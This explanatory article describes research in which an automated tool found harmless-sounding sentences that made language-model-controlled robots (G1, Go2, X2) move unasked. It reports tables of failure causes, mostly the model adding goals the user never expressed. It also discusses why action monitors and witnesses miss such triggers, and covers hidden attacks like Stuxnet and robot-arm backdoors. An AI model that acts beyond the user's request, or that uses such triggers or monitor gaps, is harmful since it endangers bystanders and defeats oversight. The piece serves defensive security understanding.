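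The researchers built an automated tool that searched for sentences that made a robot move without asking it to. The tool ran more than 133,000 tests, all in a laboratory on the researchers' own robots. The researchers sorted the failures by where the misunderstanding arose. For some tests, they replaced the robot's own language model with Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, and the table shows those cases separately.

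| What went wrong | Robot's own model | Gemini as planner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model understood the user, but the action program misread its response | 32 | 46 | 78 |
| The model mistook a remark for a request | 34 | 36 | 70 |
| The model understood the words but added a goal that the user had not expressed | 664 | 576 | 1,240 |

The robot's action departed from its model's decision in only 78 of the 1,388 cases (5.6%). In one, a user asked for computer code that happened to contain the name of a punch. The G1's language model correctly treated this as a request for text, but the action program read the name as a command and the robot punched. In the other 94%, the robot carried out its model's decision, and the decision was wrong. For example, when someone asked the X2 to imagine a soft embrace, it gave a hug.

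A monitor that compared the robot's actions with its model's decisions could therefore catch only a small share of these failures. To catch the rest, it would have to compare the actions with what the user had asked for. The counts don't measure how often the robot would fail in everyday use, because the tool searched for sentences that cause problems.

Huang and colleagues did not study whether users notice these mistakes. Most people would notice a punch, a hug or a sudden jump. Smaller gestures are easier to overlook on a robot that moves constantly, such as the Go2, which responded with an action to more than 99% of the test inputs. The G1 did so at most 43% of the time.

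Even a user who noticed the movement would probably think that the robot had misheard. The user might not be able to reproduce it, because at most half of the candidate sentences for the Go2 worked again when the researchers replayed them. An attacker could also say something harmless in front of witnesses, who would have nothing suspicious to report. A user could set off the same movement by accident. In a test of ten sentences on the G1, the unchanged sentences set off the original action 72% of the time, and paraphrases did so 50% of the time.

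Some failures are not visible. In a separate check on the G1, the researchers compared the commands in the robot's logs with motion-capture recordings.

| Result of the command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Motion capture recorded the action | 831 |
| The robot was in the wrong state to carry it out, such as sitting when told to walk | 855 |
| The action was of a kind that motion capture does not record | 97 |
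| Total | 1,783 |

In nearly half of these cases, the robot's software received an order to act, but a bystander would have seen the robot do nothing. If the robot had been standing, the same order might have made it walk into someone. Other actions can succeed without any visible movement. The commands that the researchers recovered from the Go2's firmware include taking a picture and uploading the robot's data, either of which a user could easily miss.

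### Attacks that came to light

The best-known confirmed attack with a hidden physical effect was on industrial machines. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. The alarm thresholds described earlier can't detect an attack when the monitor receives only false readings that look normal. The operators could still see centrifuges breaking down, but that also happens without an attack.

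Industrial robot arms could allow a similar kind of sabotage. According to Mayoral-Vilches, Quarta and colleagues examined a controller for such arms in 2017 and found backdoors in its firmware and ways to bypass its login. They also considered how an intruder could make a compromised arm introduce small errors into the products it makes. The operator might see the arm moving as usual, and would learn of the error only when someone measured a part or the part failed. The study is evidence of what an attacker could do, not of malicious use.

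Some confirmed attacks on household robots have been much less stealthy. In 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in people's homes and shouted abuse through the speakers. The owners found out because the intruders wanted to be heard. If an intruder had only watched through the camera, the owners might not have noticed.

### What never enters the record

Lists of incidents leave out fully concealed attacks because nobody knows they happened. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici wrote in a 2025 review, quoted by Mayoral-Vilches, that there had been "no major, publicly documented cyberattacks" on humanoids. Attacks that were never made public may still have occurred. If each hidden attack has a 1% chance of coming to light, there is still about a 5% chance that none of 300 such attacks would appear in the public record.

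A few known cases would not solve the problem. Suppose there have been 100 overt attacks and people recognised and reported 80 of them. The table gives three possible numbers of hidden attacks.

| Hidden attacks | Share that come to light | Expected public record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 80 overt, 1 hidden |
| 100 | 1% | 80 overt, 1 hidden |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 80 overt, 1 hidden |

The expected record is the same in each case, although the number of hidden attacks varies a hundredfold. An estimate from the record alone would be that about 1% of attacks are hidden, when the true share could be anywhere from 9 to 91%. To narrow that range, we would need to know what share of hidden attacks are discovered, which we can't learn from the record.

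Visible events can also be recorded with the wrong cause. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes a humanoid that fell on its back and thrashed its limbs in front of a crowd in Beijing after its remote control reportedly lost contact. Videos spread within days, and everyone treated it as a malfunction. That is the more likely explanation, but Qu's hijacked robot also stopped responding to its controller before it moved violently, so a spectator could not have told a malfunction from an attack.

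*Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (OECD, 2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an earlier case in which a Unitree H1 lunged at a visitor who had held out a hand at a festival in Tianjin. The entry attributes this to "a programming or sensor error", which suggests that nobody had established which of the two was responsible. Such entries are useful for counting visible failures, but they can't rule out an attack.

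The record of discovered flaws has a different bias, because it depends on where researchers look. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* cites Tech Times figures for 2025, in which academic and research customers, together with developers buying for themselves, made up 74% of the company's humanoid sales. These are the customers most likely to take a robot apart. Robots used only inside factories could have just as many flaws, with far fewer of them known. Qiao reports that the Darknavy team gained control of a robot dog from another company, Deep Robotics, in an hour.

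Inspecting robots chosen at random from those in use would give a better estimate of the share compromised than incident reports do. Investigators could examine each robot as closely as the researchers examined the G1, whether or not its owner had noticed anything wrong. If they found none compromised among 300, the highest plausible share would be about 1%, as with the 300 observers who notice nothing, but only for the kinds of compromise the inspection could detect.
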